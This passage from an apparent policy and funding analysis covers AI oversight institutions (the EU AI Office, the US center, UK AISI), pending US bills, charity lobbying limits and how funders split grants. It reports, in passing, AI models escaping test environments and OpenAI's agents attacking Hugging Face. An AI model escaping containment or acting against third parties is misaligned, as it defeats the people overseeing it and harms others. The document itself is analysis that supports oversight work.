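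A company loses much less by holding back one model for a few months than by leaving the European market. A developer that expected trouble could launch in the US first and in Europe later, so the Office might find a flaw only after millions of Americans had used the model. The Commission can't force a company to launch in Europe, and it's doubtful whether it can demand early access to a model the company doesn't plan to sell there. Developers do sometimes offer early access voluntarily. According to Agence Europe, Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to Mythos before the Office had any enforcement powers. But the British institute's experience shows that a developer can easily change its mind.

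Secrecy is a harder limit. The US nuclear agency could write warning signs for Anthropic because it knows how to build nuclear weapons, and it won't share that knowledge with FAR.AI's consortium in Brussels. Even close partners keep some information from each other. *Looking ahead* (2025), an Oxford paper on the AI Office and the British institute, recommends that the two coordinate on evaluation metrics and tell each other about incidents, but work separately where confidentiality requires it. So one body's findings won't automatically reach all the others. As with the American states, secrecy matters less for work on loss of control.

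The US government may also push back, since doing so is on the US center's task list. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) predicted that the new powers would worsen relations between the Commission and the big American developers. An American nonprofit that helps the EU regulate those companies will probably face questions from Congress. According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026), Virkkunen has acknowledged Washington's resistance to international rules but promised to keep seeking an agreement. The EU also backs a plan by Finland and Norway, signed by 20 other countries, for an international body to monitor AI safety, and Britain is promoting its own Manchester Compact.

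Lastly, the European mandate could drift as the American one did. It is better protected, because it rests on a law and the Commission explicitly counts loss of control among the risks, so no single official can quickly remove it. According to Lawfare, the Commission's proposal to delay other parts of the AI Act to as late as December 2027 did not directly affect the powers over general-purpose models. But an office can drift without any change in the law. It could assign its few staff to copyright and cybersecurity, both of which were in the first round of questions, and leave loss of control to a €1.8 million contract. Uuk reported in October that the Commission was already facing criticism in Europe over the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

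Independent organizations should therefore treat the AI Office as an additional safeguard. It can compel developers to answer questions, which the US center never could, and it funds work on loss of control that the center doesn't do. However, it can't guarantee that it will see a model before Americans use it, and it won't learn what US intelligence officers and weapons scientists know. Outside groups can help it most by providing tests that other governments could also run, so the privacy clause in its contracts is worth debating before the current ones expire.

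## Campaigning to restore and protect the institutes' mandates

The EU AI Office can demand documents from developers because legislators gave it that power. No law establishes the US center or UK AISI, and nonprofits in both countries are trying to protect the institutes or win them stronger mandates. US campaigners could ask for four things, which different people can grant.

| Demand | Who can grant it | What could still go wrong |
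|---|---|---|
| Resume publication | The White House | A later official stops it again |
| More money | Congress, year by year | The center spends it all on cyber tests |
| A law establishing the center | Congress and the president | The law leaves out loss of control or permits secrecy |
| Loss of control on the task list | The commerce secretary, or Congress | Nobody pays for the tests or sees the results |

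None of these guarantees the others. A center with $100 million a year and secure legal status could still test only for hacking and biological weapons and share the results with nobody outside government.

The demands are worth more together, though. In the earlier invented example, publishing its findings would raise the security-focused institute's total from 0.021 to 0.063. Testing for loss of control more often (0.5 instead of 0.2) would on its own raise it to about 0.053. Doing both would raise it to 0.158, a gain almost twice the sum of the separate ones. So a campaign that wins on publication then has more reason to push for a wider task.

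### Letters about publication

Meeting the demand for publication requires no new law, and members of Congress have mostly pursued it by writing letters. The Office of Sen. Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026) reproduces the first letter, which Budd sent to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Budd, a Republican, supported giving the NSA a role in testing and argued that the agency could work alongside CAISI. He also argued that published findings help other researchers and steer American businesses away from unsafe Chinese models. He asked officials to allow publication "to the extent possible", a mild request that they could claim to have met while publishing almost nothing.

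In August, Democrats questioned the administration. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) went to six officials, including Cairncross and Commerce Secretary Lutnick. According to MLex's *US Senate Democrats ask White House for clarity on AI model assessment* (2026), a group led by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand asked the administration to explain how it assesses frontier models and limits access to them. Ten days later, Khanna asked Lutnick about the center's lack of a director and its missing findings on Chinese propaganda. He also pointed out that a Chinese model the center had tested with the British institute had since escaped from a test environment.

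None of these letters seems to have received a public answer. In November the center was still not publishing, and the White House, in a statement to the Associated Press carried by ABC News, mentioned only that Trump had set up a Super Intelligence Force and ordered his science advisers to report on AI risks. The Commerce Department may simply be slow to answer Congress. The House Science Committee Democrats' *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (2026) shows that the committee's senior Democrat was still asking Lutnick for overdue replies in October, though these may not concern the center.

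The minority party in Congress can ask questions but usually can't issue subpoenas. Democrats will be able to issue them when they take control in January 2027. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, expect many more hearings and subpoenas then, although they were writing about a scandal at the chipmaker Nvidia. Nonprofits could help by suggesting questions that are hard to dodge, such as how many American models the center has tested since June 9, how many of those tests checked for loss of control, and who saw the results. Officials could answer all three without revealing anything dangerous.

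### Obernolte's bill

On June 25, 2026, the House Science Committee unanimously approved a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to write the center into law. The bill would rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, replacing "Standards" with "Security".

The bill would authorize $20 million a year, twice what the center gets now, but Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate spending bill. Obernolte himself called the amount "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, which is probably more than the British institute's budget. He withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the center would need. According to Roll Call, the committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted a higher figure but didn't want it to endanger the bill.

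The *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), which the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation hosts, also asked the House in April for more money, arguing that this would help innovation and competitiveness. OpenAI's request for more money and support also fits its plan for federal rules. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) pointed out that a central requirement in that plan would be effective only if the center had enough staff and tools to keep up with every major release.

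A limit on hiring could also restrict how the center uses the money. As drafted on June 16, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would let the center hire up to 15 technical experts outside normal civil service rules and pay them no more than the vice president's salary. AI companies pay their best researchers far more. Obernolte proposed removing the cap of 15 but withdrew that amendment as well.

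The risks named in the June 16 text are cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. The text never mentions loss of control. The director would also have to reduce misuse and improve defenses against listed threats such as jailbreaks and model tampering, nearly all of which involve an attacker.

But the wording is loose enough to allow tests for loss of control. The center would measure "risks related to artificial intelligence systems, including national security risks", and "including" leaves room for other risks. The director could evaluate any relevant AI system and take any other action needed for the center's work. So the director would be free to test for loss of control but not legally required to, which is roughly the position under Lutnick's task list.

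The omission doesn't look like hostility. Two weeks earlier, Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan had released their Great American AI Act, the broader draft discussed above. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) lists loss of control among the risks that private assessors would have to consider under that draft. Asking Obernolte to add the same words to his bill about the center would therefore be a modest request.

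The director "may" release an evaluation but would not have to. This is slightly better than the present arrangement because the choice would legally belong to the director, but the commerce secretary would appoint the director. A clause on confidentiality worries me more, at least as a model for later laws. It would bar the center from publishing information from a developer without its consent, and bar federal, state and local governments from using that information to regulate the developer's related activities. A company's lawyers could argue that this covers the results of tests on a model it had lent the center. If the center then warned California about a dangerous model, the state's attorney general might be unable to use the warning.

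A useful provision that has attracted less attention would require the White House to include the director in any interagency process on AI policy and let the director send findings directly to the National Security Council. The center was left out of Gold Eagle, and its tests of Mythos had little influence on the decision to block that model, so guaranteeing the director a place in that process might do more for the fourth link, action, than another few million dollars.

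The bill gives the center no power to regulate or to demand a model, and the section expires five years after it becomes law. It would meet the demand for a law only temporarily. It would also provide some money and let the director decide how to handle publication and loss of control.

It had also stalled by the autumn. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on September 17 that none of the bills had reached the House floor. Bills that haven't passed when this Congress ends in early January will expire. If this one does, nonprofits would have a chance to get the text changed before Obernolte or someone else reintroduces it. The most useful changes would be short: adding loss of control to the named risks, replacing "may" with "shall" for at least a summary of each evaluation, and exempting test results from the confidentiality clause.

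A separate bill would widen the center's task without changing much else. Representatives George Whitesides, a Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican, introduced the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act after the attack on Hugging Face. According to a release from Whitesides' office, *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, the center would have to track how well AI systems can do AI research by themselves and include this in its pre-deployment evaluations. It could also ask developers how much of their research AI does without human review. Developers could refuse, but the center would at least have to examine one of the main ways people might lose control of AI.

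### Three stronger bills

By early December 2026, three proposals, which Hashim and colleagues compare, went well beyond Obernolte's bill on the center. Each would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of the most advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan (Democrat) | Senator Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
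| Main power | Blocking dangerous models, but no binding safety standards | A license before each release | Binding safety standards, blocked releases, emergency halts |
| Who tests | Independent verification organizations (IVOs) | IVOs | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Stage | Revised bill | Introduced December 3 | Discussion draft |

The FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan bill, which Obernolte, Trahan and four other members introduced on July 23 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The July version required safety frameworks, audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers. The maximum penalty was $1 million per violation per day (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). A developer that ignored a duty for 30 days could owe $30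 million, compared with $1 million for a violation in California. The LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* lists loss of control among the incidents that developers would have to report.

The attack on Hugging Face exposed a gap in that version. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that Suhas Subramanyam, one of the sponsors, wanted the bill to cover how developers keep models inside their test environments, and a committee vote in September. The later revision comes from Trahan, who is still talking to Obernolte, though Obernolte is not formally a sponsor.

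The SAFE AI Act is the strongest of the three on loss of control. Its evaluators would test a model before the company used it internally, as well as before its public release. Developers would be liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties, which fits what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face. The center could also limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require a certain level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues read as a power to ban fully automated AI research.

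Policy organizations disagree about whether government staff or private assessors should do the tests. The Institute for Security and Technology suggested that, with only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private assessment industry. The Federation of American Scientists fears partisan influence over agencies and prefers private auditors under government supervision. The evidence from 2026 supports both concerns. Private assessors may soften reports to keep clients, and the Commerce Department has already withheld its own results. A bill could require both kinds of test on the most capable models, so that a finding would stay hidden only if both the company and the administration wanted to suppress it.

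All three bills are unlikely to pass soon. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer, and the other two have none. Democrats will control Congress from January, but Trump could veto a bill, and he has so far preferred voluntary agreements. Under the SAFE AI Act, the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If the act became law in July 2027, those measures would start in January 2029, when the next president takes office.

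### Which nonprofits backed what

The Great American AI Act divided the groups that care about catastrophic risk, mainly because it would have overridden many state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the Alliance for Secure AI opposed it, as did Americans for Responsible Innovation, which also ran adverts. In *Congress Should Do Something*, written for the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock (2026) considered it the best federal framework yet proposed but judged that preemption would make it do more harm than good.

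The draft would also have written the US center into law. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that this provision came from an older bipartisan bill. Americans for Responsible Innovation wanted more money for the center but opposed the draft, even though it would have secured the center's existence. These positions were consistent, because the draft's harm to state laws could easily have outweighed the benefit of a firmer legal basis for an office with no power over developers.

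Seven weeks later, when the sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act with narrower preemption and stricter auditing, several critics became supporters. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *What They’re Saying* collects their statements:

- Bullock called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", but thought it would be hard to pass.
- AVERI, the auditing standards group, called it the strongest federal proposal so far, but didn't want it to override state laws until the federal replacements were ready.
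- Encode, which had been involved in California's SB 813, called it a step in the right direction with important problems left.
- Fathom, which devised the IVO plan behind SB 813, praised its reliance on independent verifiers, as did the Foundation for American Innovation.

Public Knowledge, a technology policy group, also endorsed the bill, according to Capitol Releases.

This is decent evidence that nonprofits can improve a bill. The OpenAI incident can't explain most of the July changes, because it became public only in the week the sponsors introduced the bill, when most of the rewriting must already have happened. The later shift is harder to explain. None of the three December proposals overrides stronger state laws, but by then politicians had also seen AI agents escape over the summer.

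In September, 20 organizations asked Senate leaders for more than the July bill offered: mandatory safety standards written by the government, compulsory independent evaluations, and freedom for states to go further. The group included Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Alliance for Secure AI, Encode, Public Knowledge, FAR.AI, Consumer Reports and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to these demands, while the revised FRONTIER Act lacks the binding standards. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act as a "floor – not a ceiling" for the states, and Maloy, the Republican sponsor, stressed that Utah could keep setting its own safeguards. An argument about states' rights may therefore win more Republican votes than one about catastrophe.

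### The British campaign

British campaigners start from a better position. UK AISI still publishes, already works on loss of control, and has several times the US center's funding. But no law protects it from a hostile minister or makes companies hand over their models.

Founders Pledge gave the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, $100,000 in the first half of 2026 because it believed political support for the institute had weakened and ministers could quickly dismantle it. The money pays for large opinion polls, a newsroom, and messages shared among groups that favor AI safety. The newsroom had already placed stories in the Times, the Financial Times and the Guardian, and on BBC radio.

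Press coverage doesn't show that any minister changed course, but the campaign doesn't need to achieve much to be worthwhile. If the institute's budget is about $85 million a year, the campaign's $100,000 cost is about 0.12% of it. A donor who values the institute's spending as highly as their own would break even if the campaign raised the chance of keeping one year's budget by 0.12 percentage points. The main uncertainty is whether the institute was in that much danger. There was little sign in the earlier sections that the government had cut the institute's work, and the campaign would have added nothing if that work wasn't under threat.

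In September 2026 a parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill. Prime Minister Andy Burnham responded that international principles should come first, Business Quarter reported in December. In a speech on November 30, he urged countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use, according to the Prime Minister's Office. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

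This is partly encouraging for people worried about loss of control, because a prime minister who talks about humans keeping control is unlikely to order the institute to stop studying that risk. The Cabinet committee could also help the institute's findings reach ministers quickly. But the compact needs the agreement of governments that disagree about a great deal, and it would not by itself give the institute any legal power. If OpenAI or Anthropic withholds its next model in the meantime, the institute still can't compel the company to provide it.

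Britain could pass a narrow law while it negotiates. A bill of a few pages could establish the institute, protect its right to publish, and require developers to provide models for testing before release. The bill might help the negotiations, because other governments could copy it. Campaigners will probably find it easier to win than a general AI bill covering copyright, jobs and other issues.

### What American charities can spend

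American nonprofits face a legal limit on this kind of work. Charities under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, whose donors can deduct their gifts, may lobby only to a limited extent. By default the test is whether lobbying is a "substantial part" of their activities, which is vague. A charity can instead choose a fixed formula under section 501(h). For a charity that spends $10 million a year on its charitable work, it gives:

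| Part of annual spending | Share it may spend on lobbying | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First $500,000 | 20% | $100,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 15% | $75,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 10% | $50,000 |
| Remaining $8.5 million | 5% | $425,000 |
| Total | | $650,000 |

The limit is capped at $1 million, which a charity reaches when it spends $17 million. Only a quarter of a charity's limit, $162,500 in this example, can go to grassroots lobbying, which means urging the public to contact legislators. A charity that goes over pays a 25% tax on the excess, and one that exceeds the limit by more than half over a four-year period can lose its tax exemption.

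These limits are looser than many charities assume, because lobbying covers only attempts to influence specific legislation. Asking Cairncross to let the center publish, or Lutnick to add loss of control to the task list, doesn't count because neither request requires a new law. Asking Congress to double the center's budget or amend Obernolte's bill does count. A charity can also publish a balanced analysis of a bill, even one that reaches a conclusion, without using its lobbying allowance, as long as it doesn't directly urge readers to contact legislators.

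Groups that want to do more set up a separate organization under section 501(c)(4), which can lobby without a fixed limit and take some part in election campaigns. One example is the Center for AI Safety's Action Fund, which was among the 20 organizations that appealed to the Senate. But donors generally can't deduct gifts to a 501(c)(4). If a donor saves 35 cents in tax on each deductible dollar, giving $100,000 to a charity costs $65,000, while giving it to a 501(c)(4) costs the full $100,000. Private foundations also can't earmark grants for lobbying without paying a heavy tax. It therefore makes sense for a charity to do the research and its sister organization to do most of the lobbying, with separate accounts.

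### Whether to campaign

The best reason to campaign is that only a law can compel access. Anyone can test a model that its developer has released for download, but the center and METR could test unreleased American models only because the developers agreed. A law would also outlast a minister who dislikes it, though less reliably than campaigners sometimes suggest. Congress can underfund an agency, a secretary can leave its top job unfilled, and Obernolte's version would expire after five years.

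Any new powers would also belong to whoever runs the Commerce Department. A secretary who could block any model might use that power only against companies the president disliked. Campaigners should therefore care as much about the center's duties as about its powers. If a law required the center to test every frontier model for loss of control and publish a summary within 90 days, Congress could easily see whether it had done so, and a court might be able to order it to comply. If the law merely allowed this work, an uninterested secretary could decide not to have it done.

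Caution makes most sense where a weak law could take the place of a strong one. In October, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) criticized a leaked draft that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim considered the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and feared that it would prevent better rules later. Suppose a strong law would be ten times as useful as a weak one, and passing the weak one would cut the chance of a strong one from 20% to 10%. The expected gain and loss would then roughly cancel out. Campaigners should hold out for a strong law if they think Congress will legislate on AI only once, but accept a weak one if they expect a law every few years.

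By this test, writing the center's current task list into law is less dangerous than it sounds. Obernolte's bill leaves room for work on loss of control and expires after five years, so it is unlikely to lock the center into that list. But its confidentiality clause could make things worse, and it deserves opposition even from groups that support the rest of the bill.

An organization that campaigns can also lose its access. A developer may ignore the next model request from an evaluator that publicly attacks its lobbying, and officials can be just as sensitive. METR and Apollo Research were not among the 20 organizations in September, but FAR.AI was, even though it has worked closely with Google on fixing a flaw. Most evaluators would be sensible to leave campaigning to others and concentrate on findings that campaigners can use. They can still help Congress directly, because technical advice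 given in reply to a committee's written request doesn't count as lobbying, and a developer could hardly treat it as an attack.

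## How funders divide their money among the responses

A funder can pay for both one group's tests and another group's campaign, so it has to decide how much each response gets. Few funders publish enough to show how they decided. One exception is Founders Pledge, a small funder that gave its reasons for each of the five frontier AI grants it made in the first half of 2026, which totaled $1,164,600.

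### Founders Pledge's five grants

| Recipient | Amount | Share | What the money supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI | $500,000 | 42.9% | Manipulation tests for the EU AI Office |
| Apart Research | $200,000 | 17.2% | Manipulation tests for the EU AI Office |
| EvalEval Coalition | $63,000 | 5.4% | A public dashboard of test results |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | $100,000 | 8.6% | The campaign to protect the British institute |
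| Future Matters | $301,600 | 25.9% | Coordination among nonprofits |

Founders Pledge sorts the grants by two gaps, capacity and durability. FAR.AI, Apart and EvalEval got 65.5% of the money to improve regulators' capacity to test for the right risks, compare the results and learn from earlier rounds. The remaining 34.5% went to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and Future Matters to address durability, since governments can dismantle the institutions that use the tests and organizations can waste effort duplicating each other's work.

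It makes sense to fund both better tests and the institute's survival, because a test is only useful if someone is there to use it. Suppose an institute's tests do 10 units of good a year and it has a 70% chance of surviving, so their expected value is 7 units. Making the tests a fifth better raises this to 8.4, and so does raising the chance of survival by a fifth, to 84%. The right split therefore depends on which improvement is cheaper. Founders Pledge doesn't publish an estimate of that, but it argues that defending the British institute now costs far less than rebuilding it later.

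If the five grants are sorted by the responses in this report, 60% of the money went to work for a foreign regulator, the EU AI Office, and none went to state governments or to a campaign for the US center's mandate. The EU office was about to become the first regulator with binding powers over frontier AI, so a good test could have legal consequences there. None of the grants mainly funds tests for loss of control, though manipulation tests touch on it.

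These figures cover one small fund's grants over six months, so a single grant can change the percentages substantially. Without FAR.AI's $500,000, capacity's share would have been 40% instead of 65.5%. The Founders Pledge donor community, not the fund, provided $200,000 of the money for FAR.AI and Apart. Capacity received 58% of the fund's own money.

### Coefficient Giving looks for gaps itself

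Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is by far the largest funder in the field. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, a rate that would match all five Founders Pledge grants in about two and a half hours.

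Anyone could apply to Coefficient Giving's open call for work on AI governance until January 25, 2026. The *Request for Proposals* covered model evaluations, company policies such as outside audits, government policy, international agreements, law, and research on how a catastrophe might happen. First grants were usually between $200,000 and $2 million a year, and Coefficient Giving preferred that other funders take on smaller projects. When the call closed, it announced that its staff would spend more time finding and filling gaps themselves. It expected to open more governance calls but hadn't decided when.

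Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) says that many of the funder's best grants went to organizations that didn't exist until its staff recruited a founder or helped set them up, and that an open call rarely produces such organizations. The letter also warns that a funder can come to think it has all the answers and treat grantees "almost like subcontractors".

That trap matters here because the situation changes quickly. Nobody could have known in January that the US center would stop publishing in June. A nonprofit in Sacramento or Brussels may notice such a change before a funder does. But a funder that decides for itself can move fast too. Coefficient Giving took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute to draw mathematicians into AI safety.

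Its largest recent grants mostly support research. It gave $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment organization led by Geoffrey Irving, and more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, whose chief scientist helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Epoch AI, which measures AI progress, is getting $68 million over three years, so just under a quarter of the money in these three grants is for measurement.

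Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $22,732,096 from Coefficient Giving in October 2026. This is almost exactly a third of $68 million, so it is probably the first yearly payment. This payment and two smaller grants from Coefficient Giving made up about 98% of the 2026 donations on the list. The list leaves out gifts under $70,000 and contract income. Epoch would have to shrink drastically if Coefficient Giving stopped funding it.

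### What the other large funders disclose

The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates what the main funders will give in 2026. Coefficient Giving accounts for about 56% of the total, though the bulletin counts some money twice. Longview Philanthropy, which advises rich donors, comes next at $350 million, up from $60 million in 2025. The $350 million is a rough figure because it comes from doubling the increase Longview had reported by June.

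Longview Philanthropy publishes less about where its money goes. *US AI Policy Grantmaker*, a job advertisement from mid-2026, lists American AI policy as one of Longview's main priorities and seeks people who can spot gaps and find founders to fill them. *Frontier AI Fund* states that Longview's fund of that name supported 18 organizations in its first nine months, but Longview offers the report on those grants only to people considering giving more than $100,000.

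Schmidt Sciences mainly funds academic research. The *AI safety funder bulletin* puts the funder's AI safety giving at $10 million in 2025 and gives a guess of $20 million for 2026.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund organizes grants for the donor Jaan Tallinn. It planned to distribute $20 million to $40 million in 2026, including separate rounds for climate change and animal welfare. Epoch lists two grants from the fund that year, totaling $646,000.

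The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* describes how the fund arrived at grants totaling $34.33 million. Twelve evaluators estimated how much good each extra dollar would do at each applicant, Tallinn specified how far to defer to each evaluator, and software calculated the grants from their answers. METR and FAR.AI were to get $1.47 million between them. Three groups that do advocacy, the Center for AI Safety's Action Fund, Encode and the AI Policy Institute, were to get a total of $2.92 million, about twice as much.

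METR and FAR.AI would also receive 78% of their money from the fund only if other donors gave too, while the three advocacy groups had no such condition. Applicants could opt into these terms, which the fund uses to make grantees less dependent on a single donor.

How the fund splits its money depends a lot on who the evaluators are. Six evaluators on its main track recommended $12,000 for Encode, while three on a track about protecting freedom recommended $504,000. Part of the gap may be because one group had less reason to add money once the other had done so.

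Total funding is growing, but small organizations may not find it easier to get. Longview Philanthropy's *Emerging Challenges Fund* is closing after granting more than $3.5 million from over 2,000 donors, because Longview wants to concentrate on major donors. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants of $5,000 to $200,000, is in transition and may pay late. A group like EvalEval, which needed $63,000, needs much less than Coefficient Giving usually provides in a first grant. Small funds like Founders Pledge's can therefore make a difference even though they grant little money.

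### Whether private tests let governments off the hook

A government that gets tests for free has less reason to pay for its own. Private work can also have the opposite effect by showing officials what they could require. Business groups in California opposed compulsory audits, arguing that hardly any AI auditors existed, and every competent new auditor weakens that objection.

Both claims are arguments about what officials would otherwise have done. Founders Pledge's one piece of evidence is that the US center adopted EvalEval's data format. This shows that a government will use private work, but not that it spends more or less on testing as a result.

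Even a small effect on public budgets could matter. Suppose a dollar of private testing does as much good as a dollar of the US center's $10 million budget. If a $500,000 grant made Congress five percentage points less likely to renew that budget, the expected loss of $500,000 in public money would cancel out the grant's benefit. Nobody could detect such a small change in Congress's intentions. A funder could reduce the risk by asking the agency to commit in advance to taking over the test and paying for it by a certain date.

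### Competition for staff

There is better evidence that the responses compete for people, though most of it comes from employers describing their own hiring difficulties. METR has said that hiring is its main constraint. Coefficient Giving reported that some people it wanted to hire were also considering safety jobs at AI companies, where they could earn millions of dollars a year. It was considering raising its own staff's pay and expected to help other safety organizations raise theirs.

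Funders also recruit from the groups they fund and from government. Longview Philanthropy was looking for people with experience in federal or state government, think tanks or AI companies, at salaries of $120,000 to $240,000 or more. People also move from funders to these groups. Ajeya Cotra, one of three senior AI strategists who left Coefficient Giving in 2025, later worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

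Government institutes are in the weakest position to compete for staff. A donor can raise salaries at a nonprofit within weeks, while the US center would need a new law even to hire 15 experts on the terms in Obernolte's bill. A funder that pays for higher salaries at an independent evaluator may therefore draw staff away from the institute whose mandate the funder is also trying to protect. This is an inference from how hiring works, since none of these accounts includes figures on how many people have left an institute for a nonprofit.

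*The case for AI safety capacity building work* argues that many of the latest hires at METR, Apollo Research, Epoch, the British institute and similar places would do more good by starting or joining organizations that train and recruit others. Its author, Asya, is a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving on a team that funds this kind of work. If the argument is right, money for training would eventually increase the supply of staff and ease the competition for them among all the responses, though an evaluator that needs someone this month would still have to outbid other employers.

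### One donor behind an evaluator and a campaign

Tallinn funds METR, which is supposed to report its findings whether or not they are alarming. He also funds groups that lobby for stricter rules and benefit politically from alarming news. The shared funding is public, but the claim that it biases METR is unproven.

Critics also fear the opposite bias. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how employees who got rich at AI companies give money to the organizations that oversee those companies. METR's ban on donations from these employees blocks the most direct route. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* traces the money for independent oversight to a few sources and uses a decline in Redwood's income to show how much one or two large grants can matter. Redwood's new grant is nearly three times the roughly $25 million it had received from Open Philanthropy over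 the years.

None of this shows that an evaluator changed a finding to please a donor. But a company that dislikes a finding can point to the shared donor at a congressional hearing, and some members will discount the evidence without proof of bias, so even an accurate evaluator can lose influence.

Separate funders for evaluators and campaigns would help, but this is hard to arrange because one funder supplies over half the field's money. Evaluators can at least insist on control over what they publish. Epoch AI considers whether it will have full editorial independence before it takes on a partner. It also does no lobbying and makes no policy recommendations. However, it invests some of its reserves in AI and semiconductor stocks, to have more money if AI advances quickly and its work becomes more important. That is a reasonable hedge for a group that measures progress, but an organization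 that might have to report a dangerous model shouldn't own shares that would fall after such a report.

### Coordinating 130 organizations

When Anthropic released Mythos, dozens of nonprofits each had to work out what had happened and whether to respond. Founders Pledge reports duplicated work, missed opportunities and contradictory public messages. Its grant to Future Matters, a nonprofit in Berlin, pays for standing groups in which roughly 130 organizations working on AI policy and biosecurity share information and plan together. Future Matters took over two of the international groups from organizations that couldn't keep running them.

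The grant comes to about $2,300 per organization. If an employee costs $200,000 a year, the grant pays for itself once each organization saves about three days of work, which seems achievable. But Founders Pledge describes the groups' purpose, not their results. The handover is some evidence that members wanted the groups to continue, and weaker evidence that the groups reduce duplication.

Coordination can also go too far. If nonprofits had all agreed to support the Great American AI Act for the sake of unity, its sponsors would have had less reason to write the better bill that followed in July. Independent evaluators should be especially careful, because planning a shared message with campaigners would make accusations of bias much more plausible. They could share facts about a new model but stay out of discussions about messaging.

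### Checking what a grant achieved

In *AI governance work needs much better monitoring*, Lewars complains that most donors in this field never find out whether their grants worked. Lewars cites a Future Matters survey in which 13 of 22 major donors, including four of the six who worked at leading AI companies, couldn't tell whether AI governance work achieves anything.

The usual reports don't help much, because grantees tend to count what they did and not what changed. One of Lewars's clients heard that a project had made 20 policy recommendations, and learned only after asking that governments had adopted a fifth of them, some only in part. Another organization took credit for placing someone in government who had written a memo for the National Security Council on an AI safety decision, even though the administration had ignored the memo and done the opposite about a week earlier.

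Lewars suggests that funder and grantee agree in writing on a few outcomes before the grant is paid. The grantee estimates the probability of each outcome, and both sides review the results, including the failures, once a year. A climate group using this method estimated a 25% chance that it would protect certain federal energy funds and a 65% chance that a permitting bill would pass. Lewars runs an advisory firm that sells this sort of help, but the method is simple enough to use without it.

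Grantees' probability estimates let a funder learn from a portfolio in which most grants fail. Suppose ten grantees each name one outcome and give it a 40% chance. The funder should expect about four successes, and two wouldn't be alarming. If the estimates were accurate and the outcomes independent, the chance of no successes would be 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6%, so a funder that saw none should conclude that its grantees are overconfident.

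Someone who has done such reporting inside an organization replied that it takes much longer than the half day Lewars allows, and that several funders may each want different measures. Lewars agreed that funders should share a set of measures but still thought half a day was enough. Lewars also accepts that attribution is a deeper problem, since several groups usually work on the same bill and nobody can tell whose effort changed it. Claiming credit in public can also annoy the legislators who did the work.

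Asya says Coefficient Giving ran surveys in 2020 and 2023 partly to check its grants. In the 2023 survey, 60% of respondents said that one of the four biggest influences on their careers was a program or organization that Asya's team was funding. This is useful evidence about training programs, but it is self-reported and doesn't test whether a policy grant changed a policy. Checking grants is becoming more important because Coefficient Giving has shortened its investigations before making grants, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator.

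The improvement in Gemini that the Founders Pledge fund credited to FAR.AI did not last, which shows why funders need to check results again later. A good measure for the new FAR.AI grant would be whether the EU AI Office runs FAR.AI's test on the next major release from each developer. Funders could judge the British campaign by the institute's budget and its freedom to publish a year later. They could judge Future Matters by how many organizations dropped a piece of work because another member was already doing it.
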